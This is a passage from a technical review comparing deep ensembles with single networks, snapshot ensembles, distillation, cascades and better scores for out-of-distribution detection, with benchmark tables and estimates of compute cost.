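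| Ten networks | 0.037 | 0.299 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The ensemble had the best Brier score on both datasets. It beat temperature scaling on calibration by the widest margin under severe corruption, because a temperature fitted to clean images does not suit badly corrupted ones. On the worst-calibrated quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets, calibration error was at least 0.180 with temperature scaling and at least 0.110 with the ensemble.

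Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that five gave most of the gain. They also tested whether the ensemble did better only because it was larger. Doubling the number of filters in each layer of a single CIFAR-10 network improved neither its accuracy nor its calibration under medium to strong corruption. But doubling the filters makes a convolutional layer about four times as large, while an ensemble of ten is ten times as large as one network, so the test does not fully control for size.

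There is less evidence on new classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were also tested on SVHN house numbers. The ensemble's predictions had high entropy, but temperature scaling produced even higher entropy. These results are again shown as histograms, without an AUROC.

In a test on bacterial DNA, an ensemble did better than the other methods but was still unreliable. The networks learned ten classes of bacteria and then classified sequences from those classes mixed with sequences from 60 unknown ones. Even among the ensemble's predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9, fewer than 65% were correct.

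Ensembles did not always perform best. On MNIST, a Bayesian network trained by variational inference was less accurate than the ensemble on ordinary digits but gave more uncertain predictions on letters. On advertising data with a large share of the categories scrambled, Monte Carlo dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble.

### A current benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) published a broad comparison of methods in their paper on *probly*, a software package for measuring uncertainty. They used ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet and ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10, and ran each method three times. The near-OOD sets for ImageNet were SSB-hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets were iNaturalist and Textures. For CIFAR-10, the OOD sets were CIFAR-100, MNIST, SVHN, Textures and Places365.

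The deep ensemble had ten members, and Monte Carlo dropout averaged 100 passes through one network. The comparison also included two kinds of ensemble that need fewer parameters, each with ten members. In a shared-backbone ensemble, the members use the same feature extractor and differ only in their last layer. In BatchEnsemble, the members share each layer's weight matrix, and each member rescales it with its own small vectors.

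The table gives the AUROC for OOD detection in percent:

| Method | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 77.7 | 77.9 | 87.2 | 91.2 |
| Deep ensemble | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 77.3 | 78.0 | 83.8 | 89.4 |
| Shared-backbone ensemble | 68.1 | 73.3 | 50.2 | 49.8 |
| BatchEnsemble | 75.1 | 76.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |

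Of the four multi-prediction methods, only the deep ensemble clearly improved on a single network. It gained 4.1 points on far-OOD images for ImageNet and 2.9 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10. Its 1.6-point gain on far-OOD images for CIFAR-10 is less certain, because the single network's result had a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the three runs. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, ten networks gained only 0.6 points. The shared-backbone ensemble did no better than guessing on CIFAR-10.

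Gains in classification were also small. Hofman and colleagues let each classifier decline the images it was most uncertain about, and averaged its accuracy on the remaining images over all possible shares of declined ones:

| Method | ImageNet (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 92.7 | 99.3 |
| Deep ensemble | 93.5 | 99.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.1 | 99.0 |
| Shared-backbone ensemble | 90.2 | 99.4 |
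| BatchEnsemble | 91.2 | 99.3 |

The shared-backbone ensemble did slightly better than a single network at this task on CIFAR-10, even though it could not detect OOD images at all. Good results on familiar images are therefore not evidence that a method can recognise unfamiliar ones.

The ImageNet results probably understate how much separate training can improve detection. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and trained for 20 more epochs (passes through the training data), so they differed only because of the randomness in this further training. The CIFAR-10 networks started from different random weights, as the deep ensemble method requires.

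The test images may also make the gain look smaller than it is. The near-OOD result is the average of the ensemble's AUROC on NINCO (84.9%) and SSB-hard (71.7%). SSB-hard contains many known objects, and recognising them lowers a network's AUROC.

The choice of score matters as much as the number of networks. The benchmark scored the deep ensemble by mutual information, which Xia and Bouganis had found to be a poor score for large photographs. The credal wrapper used the same ten trained networks and did better on all four groups of test sets:

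| Score from the same ten networks | ImageNet near | ImageNet far | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutual information | 78.3 | 82.0 | 90.1 | 92.8 |
| Credal wrapper | 80.0 | 82.8 | 91.8 | 95.2 |

With the credal wrapper, the ensemble's gain over one network on CIFAR-10 rises to 4.6 points for near-OOD images and 4.0 points for far-OOD images. The wrapper's score and mutual information both measure how much the members' predictions differ, so disagreement can be more useful than the results for mutual information alone suggest.

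A poor measure of disagreement can worsen detection by more than the ensemble improves it. Hofman and colleagues also tried a measure that is zero whenever all members choose the same class, however much their confidence varies. On NINCO, it lowered the ensemble's AUROC from 84.9% to 78.0%. On CIFAR-100 images, with networks trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the AUROC from 90.1% to 79.9%.

Some methods that need only one trained network matched the deep ensemble on some tests. Temperature scaling reached 78.8% on near-OOD images for ImageNet, slightly above the score from the ensemble's mutual information. The Laplace method, which fits a Gaussian distribution around the weights of a trained network, reached 78.5% on near-OOD and 82.1% on far-OOD images for ImageNet, but it did slightly worse than an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.

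DDU, which measures how typical an image's features are of the training classes, showed the opposite pattern, reaching 89.9% and 93.5% on CIFAR-10, close to the ensemble, but only 68.1% on near-OOD images for ImageNet. Unlike DDU and the Laplace method, the ensemble detected OOD images better than a single network on all four groups of test sets.

### Brain signals

The gain can disappear when the familiar data are noisy. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* (Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues, 2026) studies brain-computer interfaces, which turn electrical signals measured on the scalp into commands. A typical system learns to tell apart a few imagined movements, such as moving the left or the right hand. If the user does something else, the system should not act.

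They trained small convolutional networks separately for each person on three of four kinds of movement or rest, and used the fourth as the OOD class. Each class took its turn as the unknown one. The ensemble had five networks, and Monte Carlo dropout used 50 passes. The table gives the median AUROC for detecting the unknown class, in percent:

| Recordings | People | One network | Ensemble | Monte Carlo dropout |
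| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BNCI2014 | 9 | 54.7 | 54.2 | 59.7 |
| Schirrmeister2017 | 12 | 54.5 | 58.0 | 73.7 |
| Stieger2021 | 62 | 66.5 | 68.6 | 67.9 |

In a statistical model covering all three sets of recordings, the ensemble was 1.4 points better at detection than one network, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.46 after correction for multiple comparisons). The ensemble did classify the known movements slightly better on all three sets. On Stieger2021, for example, its classification AUROC was 92.3%, against 91.2% for one network.

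Monte Carlo dropout was 7.1 points better than one network, and the difference was significant. Much of the gain came from Schirrmeister2017, where people moved rather than imagined moving. Dropout did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 in the *probly* benchmark, so neither method is better for every kind of data.

Mulder and colleagues attribute the weak results to the noise in brain signals. A network is often unsure about a familiar movement, so its uncertainty about an unfamiliar one does not stand out. Averaging several networks does not remove noise in the recording itself.

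Detection was generally better for people whose known movements were easy to classify. For the ensemble on Stieger2021, the rank correlation between classification and detection performance was 0.75. But some people had a classification AUROC of about 95% and a detection AUROC below 50%, so good classification does not guarantee that the detector works for a particular user.

### Medical data

On medical images, ensembles often perform best, but sometimes only by a small margin. *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology* tested how well several methods identify wrong predictions on images of tissue. Deep ensembles did best, but added little information beyond the softmax probabilities. Averaging one network's predictions over altered copies of each image often worked almost as well. The test covered errors in general, not new classes,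 so it is only indirect evidence about OOD detection.

The systematic review *Uncertainty Estimation in Medical Image Classification* describes a more direct test by Berger and colleagues on chest X-rays. The best detector was ODIN, a single-network method that combines temperature scaling with small changes to the input, and it outperformed the ensemble.

Classification of medical images also improves with more networks. In *Bayesian uncertainty estimation for detection of long-tailed and unseen conditions*, the F1 score, which combines the rates of missed cases and false alarms, was 84.4% for one network, 85.8% for five and 86.3% for ten. Going from one network to five added 1.4 points, and going from five to ten added 0.5, so the gains levelled off less sharply than on ImageNet.

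Ensembles may help more in regression, where a network predicts a number and gives no class probabilities from which to compute an entropy. *Leveraging uncertainty estimates for drug response prediction in cancer cell lines* tested models that predict how cancer cells respond to drugs. When the gene measurements came from a different laboratory technology, the variance predicted by a single network did not reveal the change, but the disagreement among an ensemble of such networks did.

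### Small training sets

Averaging may also help more when training data are scarce. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) averaged 500 networks drawn from one Bayesian network rather than trained separately. With 500 MNIST digits as training data, entropy detected pictures of clothes with an AUROC of 83.1%, compared with 52.4% for an ordinary network. With 5,000 digits, the AUROC was 94.2%, compared with 79.3%.

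Part of this gain comes from better classification. With 500 training digits, the Bayesian network was right 92.6% of the time and the ordinary one 84.2%. When the networks started with ImageNet weights and then learned from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, averaging raised the AUROC of entropy by only 0.3 to 1.1 points on four OOD test sets. Pretraining seems to make up for much of what the small training set lacks, which leaves less for averaging to correct.

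## What does an ensemble cost to train, store and run?

Five networks need five times as much storage as one, and five times as much computation both to train and to make each prediction. Extra hardware can shorten the wait but does not reduce the total computation. Adding adversarial training at least doubles the training computation. Several methods reduce some of these requirements, but each leaves others unchanged and loses part of the ensemble's benefit.

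### Which costs grow with the number of networks

The table compares M networks with one network of the same kind:

| Cost | On one machine | On M machines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training computation | M times | M times |
| Training time | M times | About the same |
| Storage for the weights | M times | M times in total, one network on each machine |
| Computation per prediction | M times | M times |
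| Time per prediction | M times | About the same |

A single machine can train the members one after another, so it needs working memory for only one network at a time.

*LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter, Halbheer and colleagues, 2024) measured the time and memory used by vision transformers with 87 million weights each, fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. On one A100 GPU, a single network took 114 seconds per epoch to train, and it classified an image in 5.2 milliseconds using 1.4 GB of memory. An ensemble of 16 took about 30 minutes per epoch to train. It took 83 milliseconds to classify an image if the networks ran one after another, and keeping them all in memory required about 22 GB. Running the networks in parallel on 16 GPUs could restore the speed of a single network.

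The extra networks did not reliably improve detection. With MSP as the score, the 16 networks raised the AUROC from 75.6% to 79.0% for CIFAR-10 images but lowered it from 76.4% to 74.8% for SVHN house numbers. The drop is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. All the networks started from the same pretrained weights, which may have made their errors more alike.

Small networks take much less time to train. Sakai, Tsuge and Hasegawa (2025), in *Noisy Deep Ensemble*, trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on one consumer GPU. Two networks took 2.1 hours and ten took 10.4, or a little over an hour each. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* reports that 75 epochs of training, plus evaluation, took about 15 minutes for one ResNet-18 and an hour and a quarter for four. Using four networks instead of one raised the AUROC on SVHN from 89.3% to 92.4%.

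A small network may also leave part of a GPU idle, so several members can train side by side in less than M times the time. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026) reports that ensembles of 32 members took 2.7 times as long to train as a single model with the slimmest of three network designs, and 17 times as long with another. Those members shared most of their layers, so fully separate networks would save less time.

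*Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) found that energy use grew roughly in proportion to GPU hours when a single network was trained on more data with more GPUs. The energy needed to train an ensemble should grow in the same way, since each member uses its own GPU hours. Spreading the members across more machines should therefore not reduce the total.

*Energy-Aware Ensemble Learning for Coffee Leaf Disease Classification* (2026) reports that training one small classifier of coffee leaf diseases required, on average, 0.124 kWh and just under 13 minutes. Training five would use about 0.62 kWh. The CPU used most of the energy, so these figures are a poor guide to training that relies mainly on a GPU.

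The same study found that combining and evaluating the trained networks took about one-eighteenth of the energy needed to train one of them. However, predictions can use more computation than training if the system makes enough of them. A prediction takes one forward pass through the network, which computes the output. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the loss depends on each weight and takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on CIFAR-10's 50,000 images for 200 epochs therefore takes about as much computation as 50,000 × 200 × 3 = 30 million predictions. A system that classifies 100 images a second makes that many in about three and a half days. This holds for any M, because the computation for training and for prediction both grow in proportion to M.

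### What adversarial training adds

The amount of computation adversarial training needs depends on how many forward and backward passes each training step takes. We assume that all members have the same design and train on the same data for the same number of epochs, and we ignore data-loading time.

1. **Plain training** needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch of images. Five networks cost five plain training runs.
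2. **One-step adversarial training** uses the first forward and backward pass to find the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the pixels. It then alters the images and needs a second forward and backward pass to train on the altered copies. Each network costs two plain runs, so five cost ten.
3. **Seven-step adversarial training** recomputes the pixel gradient at each of seven small steps, then trains on the result. That makes eight forward and backward passes, so five networks cost 40 plain runs.

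The total can be lower than 40 plain runs in practice, because the seven attack steps do not need gradients for the weights. Computing those gradients takes about half of the backward pass, so skipping them reduces the computation in each attack step by about a third and the total to about 28 plain runs.

At Sakai and colleagues' speed, five plain networks would take 5.2 hours to train on one GPU, the one-step version 10.4 hours and the seven-step version about 42 hours. Five GPUs would cut these times to about 1, 2 and 8 hours. Training the members in parallel does not shorten the attack itself, because each step starts from the result of the previous one.

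These figures leave out the search for good settings, such as the learning rate and weight decay. Suppose the search tries 20 settings on single networks and then uses the best one to train the final network or networks. The table gives the total in plain training runs:

| Type of training | One network, no search | Five networks, no search | One network, with search | Five networks, with search |
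| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1 | 5 | 21 | 25 |
| One-step adversarial | 2 | 10 | 42 | 50 |
| Seven-step adversarial | 8 | 40 | 168 | 200 |

With the search included, five networks take only 19% more training than one. The relative increase is therefore smallest for people who would do a long search anyway and largest for those who reuse known settings. This assumes tuning one network at a time. With Fredsgaard and Schmidt's joint tuning of weight decay, trying 20 values would take 20 ensembles, or 100 single-network runs.

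Training five networks with one-step adversarial training takes as much compute as training ten without it, and twice as much as training five without it. For natural photographs, neither adversarial training nor five more networks is clearly worth the extra compute, because adversarial training often worsens detection and networks beyond the fifth add little.

### Snapshot ensembles: several members from one run

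A snapshot ensemble saves copies of one network at several points during a single training run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divided the run into M equal cycles and controlled the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step:

α = (α₀/2) · [1 + cos(πs/S)]

Here α₀ is the highest learning rate, S the number of steps in a cycle and s the number of steps since the cycle began. With α₀ = 0.2, the rate is 0.2 at the start, 0.1 halfway through and close to 0 at the end. As the rate falls, the network settles into a place where the loss is low, and the program saves the network's weights. The rate then jumps back to 0.2, which pushes the network out of that place so it can settle in another.

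An ensemble of six snapshots from a 300-epoch run of a 40-layer DenseNet had an error rate of 21.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 24.4% for one network trained in the ordinary way. Huang and colleagues found that snapshot ensembles were about as accurate as two independent networks trained for 300 epochs each. The gain was smaller on ImageNet, where two snapshots reduced the error from 24.0% to 23.3%. Three gave almost no improvement, probably because each cycle was too short.

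The short cycles are also why the method does not start each one from new random weights. With a 100-layer DenseNet, six short runs from new starting weights had an error rate of 18.4%, compared with 17.4% for snapshots. Independent starts give more variety, but a large network needs more than 50 epochs to train well.

Huang and colleagues did not test OOD detection. Thuy and Benoit (2024), in *Fast and Reliable Uncertainty Quantification with Neural Network Ensembles*, did so with small networks that learned to recognise five industrial parts from synthetic images. Both of their ensembles had eight members. The costs are relative to one network:

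| Method | Training time | Prediction time | Stored weights | Accuracy on known parts (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 97.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 8 | 8 | 8 | 98.5 |
| Snapshot ensemble | 1 | 8 | 8 | 97.2 |

On images of ten unfamiliar parts, the most common entropy was about 0.95 bits for the deep ensemble and 0.75 for the snapshot ensemble, out of a maximum of 2.32. The snapshot ensemble was also moderately uncertain about known parts, which makes them harder to separate from unfamiliar ones.

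Thuy and Benoit reported accuracy rather than AUROC, measuring it on a mixture of 1,500 known and 3,000 unknown parts after discarding uncertain predictions. Every prediction on an unknown part counted as wrong. When only the most certain predictions remained, a single network was right about 45% of the time and the deep ensemble about 65%. The snapshot ensemble did worse than the deep ensemble at every threshold.

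They also criticise the snapshot ensemble because its uncertainty about unknown parts came mostly from individual members rather than from disagreement between them. This matters less than they suggest, since Xia and Bouganis found that the members' average entropy detected unfamiliar photographs about as well as the entropy of the averaged prediction did. The snapshot ensemble's uncertainty about known parts is a more serious problem for a detector.

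Newer experiments also show little or no gain in accuracy from snapshots. Mühlematter and colleagues tested transformers on CIFAR-100, where an ensemble of 16 snapshots was 77.0% accurate, compared with 76.6% for one network and 79.8% for an ensemble of 16 separately fine-tuned networks. Sakai and colleagues found that an ensemble of ten ResNet-18 snapshots was less accurate on CIFAR-100 (70.4%) than one ordinary network (73.5%).

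Their successor method, the Noisy Deep Ensemble, trains one parent network for 200 epochs. It then copies the parent, adds random noise to each copy's weights and trains each copy for another 50 epochs. Training M members takes the equivalent of 1 + M/4 full training runs, so ten members take 3.5 instead of 10. The measured time fell from 10.4 hours to 3.6.

The table gives the accuracy of ten ResNet-18 members on CIFAR-10, in percent. The noisy ensemble used uniformly distributed noise.

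| Test images | One network | Noisy Deep Ensemble | Separately trained ensemble |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 89.7 | 91.5 | 91.6 |
| Most severe corruption | 53.5 | 54.6 | 56.1 |

The noisy ensemble kept 94% of the accuracy gain on ordinary images but only 41% on the most corrupted ones, so accuracy on familiar data overstates how well it replaces separate training. With another type of network, EfficientNet-B0, it lost most of the gain even on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. Sakai and colleagues did not test it on new classes.

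Both methods reduce only the cost of training. The ensemble still has to store and run every member.

### Distillation: one network that imitates the ensemble

Distillation trains a new network, called the student, to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. In the ordinary version, training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ensemble's averaged probabilities and the student's prediction. The finished detector needs storage and computation for only one network.

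Using a student increases the total training computation, because the ensemble has to be trained first. Five members and a student of the same size take six training runs, plus the ensemble's predictions on the training images. These predictions add the equivalent of about 1.7 runs if the program crops or flips the images differently in every epoch and the ensemble labels each new version. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, training the student alone takes as much computation as 30 million forward passes. Each later prediction takes four fewer forward passes with the student than with the ensemble, so the savings equal the computation used to train the student after 7.5 million predictions.

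Ordinary distillation also discards the disagreement between ensemble members, because the student is trained only on their average prediction. The student can still learn the entropy of that average, but its output isn't enough to recover the mutual information.

Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales (2019), in *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, trained the student to predict how the members' probabilities are spread out. The student outputs a positive number αₖ for each class k. Together these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over lists of class probabilities. The average prediction for class k is αₖ divided by the sum of all the α values, and a larger sum means the members agree more closely. Training adjusts the student to make the individual members' predictions as likely as possible under this distribution.

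Two students can therefore have the same average prediction but different mutual information:

| Student's output | Average prediction | Mutual information | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (50, 50) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.005 | The members are all unsure |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.307 | The members tend to favour different classes |

This student is harder to train because, on most training images, its distribution barely overlaps with the ensemble's at first. The members are nearly certain of the same class, while the untrained student's distribution is centred on an even split between classes. Malinin and colleagues therefore begin with a high temperature, which moves the ensemble's predictions toward an even split, and gradually lower it to 1.

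In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, the student came close to the ensemble's accuracy. It also detected OOD inputs better than either an ordinary network or one distilled in the usual way, though beating those networks is easier than matching the ensemble. The researchers acknowledge that a Dirichlet distribution may be too simple to represent everything an ensemble does.

*Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes later methods that give the student a separate output for each member. This is especially useful in regression. Suppose one member predicts 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and another predicts 20 with the same standard deviation. A student that can express only one normal distribution would learn a mean of 15 and a standard deviation of 5.1. Its most likely value would then be 15, which is very unlikely under either member's prediction. Separate outputs let the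 student reproduce both predictions.

A more basic weakness is that a student trained only on the original training images may copy the ensemble closely on those and still behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Adding other images to the student's training set could help, but the detector would then depend on how well those images represent the inputs it later receives. Anyone who distils an ensemble for detection should therefore test the student on OOD inputs, even if its accuracy matches the ensemble's.

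### Cascades: extra members only for uncertain inputs

A cascade runs one network first and uses the others only when the first is uncertain. This reduces the average computation per prediction, but M networks still need M times as much training computation and storage as one. If a share r of the inputs goes on to the other networks, the average is 1 + r(M − 1) forward passes per input. With five networks and 20% of inputs sent on, this is 1.8 passes instead of 5. The average rises if many unfamiliar inputs arrive at once, because the first network is usually uncertain about more of them.

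This works well for classification when the first network's confident answers are usually right. It is riskier for OOD detection, where confident answers on unfamiliar inputs are the errors that the other members should correct. In the earlier example of three networks, network A gave an unfamiliar input a confidence of 0.90, while the average was 0.40. A cascade that runs the other networks only when confidence is below 0.6 would stop at network A and fail to flag the input as unfamiliar.

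A cascade could lose an ensemble's entire detection gain. In Fang and colleagues' results, with the energy score and a threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images, a single DenseNet-121 wrongly accepted 55.3% of iNaturalist images on average, compared with 49.2% for an ensemble of four. A cascade that ran the other three networks only on images flagged by the first would need just 1.15 forward passes for the average ImageNet image. But it would never run them on images the first network accepted, so it would wrongly accept at least 55.3% of the iNaturalist images.

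A better rule for detection is to run the other members only on images that the first network scores near the threshold, on either side. The other members can then add warnings as well as cancel them, while clearly familiar and clearly unfamiliar images go through only one network. If 30% of familiar images score near the threshold, familiar images need an average of 1.9 passes instead of 4.

The right width for this range depends on how much the members' scores differ for the same image. A narrow range may be enough when the scores are similar, but it would probably lose much of the benefit with a score such as RankFeat, whose results varied widely between equally accurate networks. A cascade also needs separate thresholds for images scored by the first network alone and images scored by the others too, because averaging usually lowers confidence. It cannot use mutual information for images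 that stop at the first network, since that score measures disagreement between networks.

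## Would one network do as well for the same compute?

The compute used to train and run five networks could instead go into one larger network, or into better training for a network of the same size. Switching to a better OOD score usually takes less compute than either, because it needs no retraining. On standard image benchmarks, a well-chosen score or training method often lets one network detect unfamiliar images as well as an ensemble does, though the ensemble usually classifies familiar images more accurately. Whether one larger network can match an ensemble is harder to judge, because most comparisons measure accuracy or loss rather than the detection of new classes.

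### One larger network

Making every layer of a convolutional network w times as wide multiplies its weights and computation by about w², because each layer's inputs and outputs both grow. Four networks of the original width therefore need about as much computation as one network twice as wide.

The Brier score of an ensemble of M networks follows the formula A + B/M, where A is the error that all training runs share and B/M is the error from the randomness of training. Adding networks reduces only B/M, while using a wider network can also reduce A.

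Abe and colleagues compared ensembles of four small networks with a single larger one, WideResNet-18-4, after training all of them on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer set of images collected in the same way as CIFAR-10, and CINIC-10 shows the same ten classes in images taken from ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Ensemble | Test images | Ensemble | One larger network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
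| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10.1 | 86.1 | 86.3 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 93.4 | 94.3 |
| VGG-11 | CINIC-10 | 67.9 | 68.8 |

They then measured, for each image, how much ensembling and the larger network each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The two sets of gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, which is about as similar as the gains of two ensembles with matching accuracy.

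This result implies that images on which the members disagree tend to be the ones on which a larger network would also do better, because the variance between the members' predictions is exactly their average Brier score minus the Brier score of their averaged prediction. For example, if two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) and the first class is correct, their Brier scores are 0.02 and 1.62, which average 0.82. The ensemble's score is 0.50, and the difference of 0.32 is the variance.

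Abe and colleagues also used 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks to study how error on the original test images relates to error on shifted ones. When the two errors are plotted against each other, single networks fall close to a line, and ensembles fall on the same line. An ensemble with 6% error on CIFAR-10 makes about as many mistakes on CINIC-10 as a single network with 6% error. The same held for log loss and the Brier score, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures. The exception was expected calibration error on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles did somewhat better than the trend for single networks.

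The study does not settle whether one network would do as well for the same compute, because it matched the models by performance rather than compute. If the 4 in WideResNet-18-4 means four times the width of an ordinary ResNet-18, the larger network needs about 16 times the computation of one ResNet-18, or four times that of the ensemble. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that the choice may depend on performance within a given budget, and that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They also did not test whether a larger network detects new classes.

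### Larger networks and new classes

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) report results in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* that allow a comparison between one network and an ensemble on new classes at similar compute, although this was not their aim. They trained ResNet-50 and Wide-ResNet-50-2 networks on ImageNet and tested them on ImageNet-O. A standard Wide-ResNet-50-2 has about 69 million weights, and three ResNet-50s have about 77 million.

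| Networks | Score | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One ResNet-50 | Entropy | 74.8 | 51.4 |
| One Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Entropy | 76.8 | 52.7 |
| One Wide-ResNet-50-2 | Energy | 76.8 | 57.1 |
| Three ResNet-50s | Entropy of the average | 76.0 | 60.3 |
| Three ResNet-50s | Mutual information | 76.0 | 62.4 |

The larger network was slightly more accurate, but the ensemble was better at detection. This result comes from only one unusual test set, on which even nine networks reached only 52.6% in the study described earlier. Still, it shows that two models with similar accuracy can differ in how well they detect out-of-distribution inputs.

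Zhang and colleagues found the same for different architectures. Two transformers, ViT-B-16 and Swin-T, classified ImageNet images with 81.1% and 81.6% accuracy, compared with 76.2% for a ResNet-50, but had no clear advantage in detection. They suspect that most post-hoc scores suit the convolutional networks they were designed for. Anyone who switches to a larger network may therefore have to change the score too.

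### Scaling results from language models

The newest comparisons of ensembling with enlarging one model use language models and measure loss, the cross-entropy of the next word or word fragment. They are indirect evidence for image detectors, but they show how the answer depends on the budget.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) compares an ensemble with a single model when training data is fixed and computation is unlimited. The ensemble's loss approaches an estimated 3.34 as more 300-million-parameter models are added, while the single model's loss approaches 3.43 as it grows. The ensemble therefore reaches a lower loss with enough computation, but these limits do not show which is better with an ordinary amount.

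*A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026) compares widening one model with ensembling several at matching budgets, again with fixed data, in a simplified model. Widening worked better at low budgets. At larger budgets, ensembles beat every single model up to a width of 256. But when single models could be up to 16 times wider, the widest one beat ensembles of up to 32 models of width 256. Ensembling the widest models lowered the loss further. An ensemble can therefore look better because the single models in the comparison were too small. Ovadia and colleagues' comparison of ten networks with one of double width has this weakness.

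Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, split a model's avoidable loss into the part that ensembling removes and the part that remains because the members share it. They found that both parts shrink as a power of the number of parameters, but the shared part shrinks faster.

For one family of models, DataDecide trained on the C4 text collection, the exponents are 0.162 for the removable part and 0.240 for the shared part. Making the models ten times larger multiplies the removable part by 10^−0.162 = 0.69 and the shared part by 10^−0.240 = 0.58, so the ratio of removable to shared loss rises by about 20%.

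Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that ensembles become competitive with a single model of the same total size as that size grows. By this argument, it is better to enlarge a small network before ensembling it. They also found that models disagreed more on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, than on ordinary web text, but they did not test whether disagreement could be used to detect out-of-distribution inputs.

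### Better scores and training on small images

Yang and colleagues compared 35 methods, including a deep ensemble, in the first version of OpenOOD. They used ResNet-18 for all the CIFAR tests and trained for 100 epochs where a method needed training.

The most relevant competitors change either the score or the training of one network:

- **KNN**, a nearest-neighbour score, measures how far an image's features are from those of the most similar training images.
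- **CutMix** pastes a patch from one training image into another and mixes their labels.
- **PixMix** mixes training images with complex patterns such as fractals.
- **LogitNorm** trains the network on logits rescaled to a fixed length, which discourages overconfidence.

The table gives AUROC for detection and accuracy on familiar CIFAR-100 images, in percent:

| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
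| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 86.9 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 77.6 | 77.1 |
| KNN | 90.5 | 92.8 | 79.9 | 82.2 | 77.1 |
| CutMix | 87.8 | 90.2 | 80.7 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| PixMix | 93.1 | 95.7 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 77.1 |
| LogitNorm | 92.5 | 96.7 | 78.4 | 81.3 | 76.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 87.3 | 90.4 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 77.1 |
| Deep ensemble | 90.6 | 93.2 | 82.7 | 80.7 | 80.5 |

On CIFAR-10, KNN with one network was about as good as the ensemble, and PixMix and LogitNorm were clearly better. Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so the 0.1-point gap between KNN and the ensemble on near-OOD images doesn't show that either is better.

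The ensemble did better on CIFAR-100, where it had the highest near-OOD AUROC and the highest accuracy of all the methods tested. On far-OOD images, however, KNN and PixMix beat it, and even temperature scaling was slightly ahead at 81.4%.

The ensemble also had the best average AUROC on four tests that split the classes of a single dataset into known and unknown ones. It averaged 86.1%, compared with 85.5% for KNN and 84.1% for PixMix. The known and unknown images in these tests share a source, so the ensemble's advantage seems to come in harder cases, where the objects differ but the photographs look alike.

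The published running times greatly exaggerate how much more compute the ensemble needs. They are 15,380 seconds for the ensemble and 85 for KNN, a ratio of 181, but they include training only for methods that train their own network. KNN's 85 seconds therefore leave out the time spent training the network it needs.

Mixup, which trains one ResNet-18 on blended images, took 3,086 seconds, almost exactly a fifth of the ensemble's time. If ordinary training takes about as long, KNN needs about 3,200 seconds including training, and the ensemble needs about five times that. PixMix beat the ensemble on CIFAR-10 with less than a third of the computation (4,537 seconds), but it did not have the ensemble's gain in accuracy.

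### Better scores and training on ImageNet

The first version of OpenOOD has no ensemble result for ImageNet, and the main table of version 1.5 has no deep ensemble. The MDSEns method in version 1.5 combines several layers of a single network rather than separate networks. Version 1.5 still shows how far one network can improve.

Zhang and colleagues combined post-hoc scores with different ways of training a ResNet-50. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing a score, while ASH removes most of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. AugMix trains the network on blends of several altered copies of each image. The table gives AUROC on ImageNet-1K in percent:

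| Training | Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Ordinary | ReAct | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| Ordinary | ASH | 78.2 | 95.7 |
| AugMix | MSP | 77.5 | 86.7 |
| AugMix | ReAct | 79.9 | 93.7 |
| AugMix | ASH | 82.2 | 96.1 |

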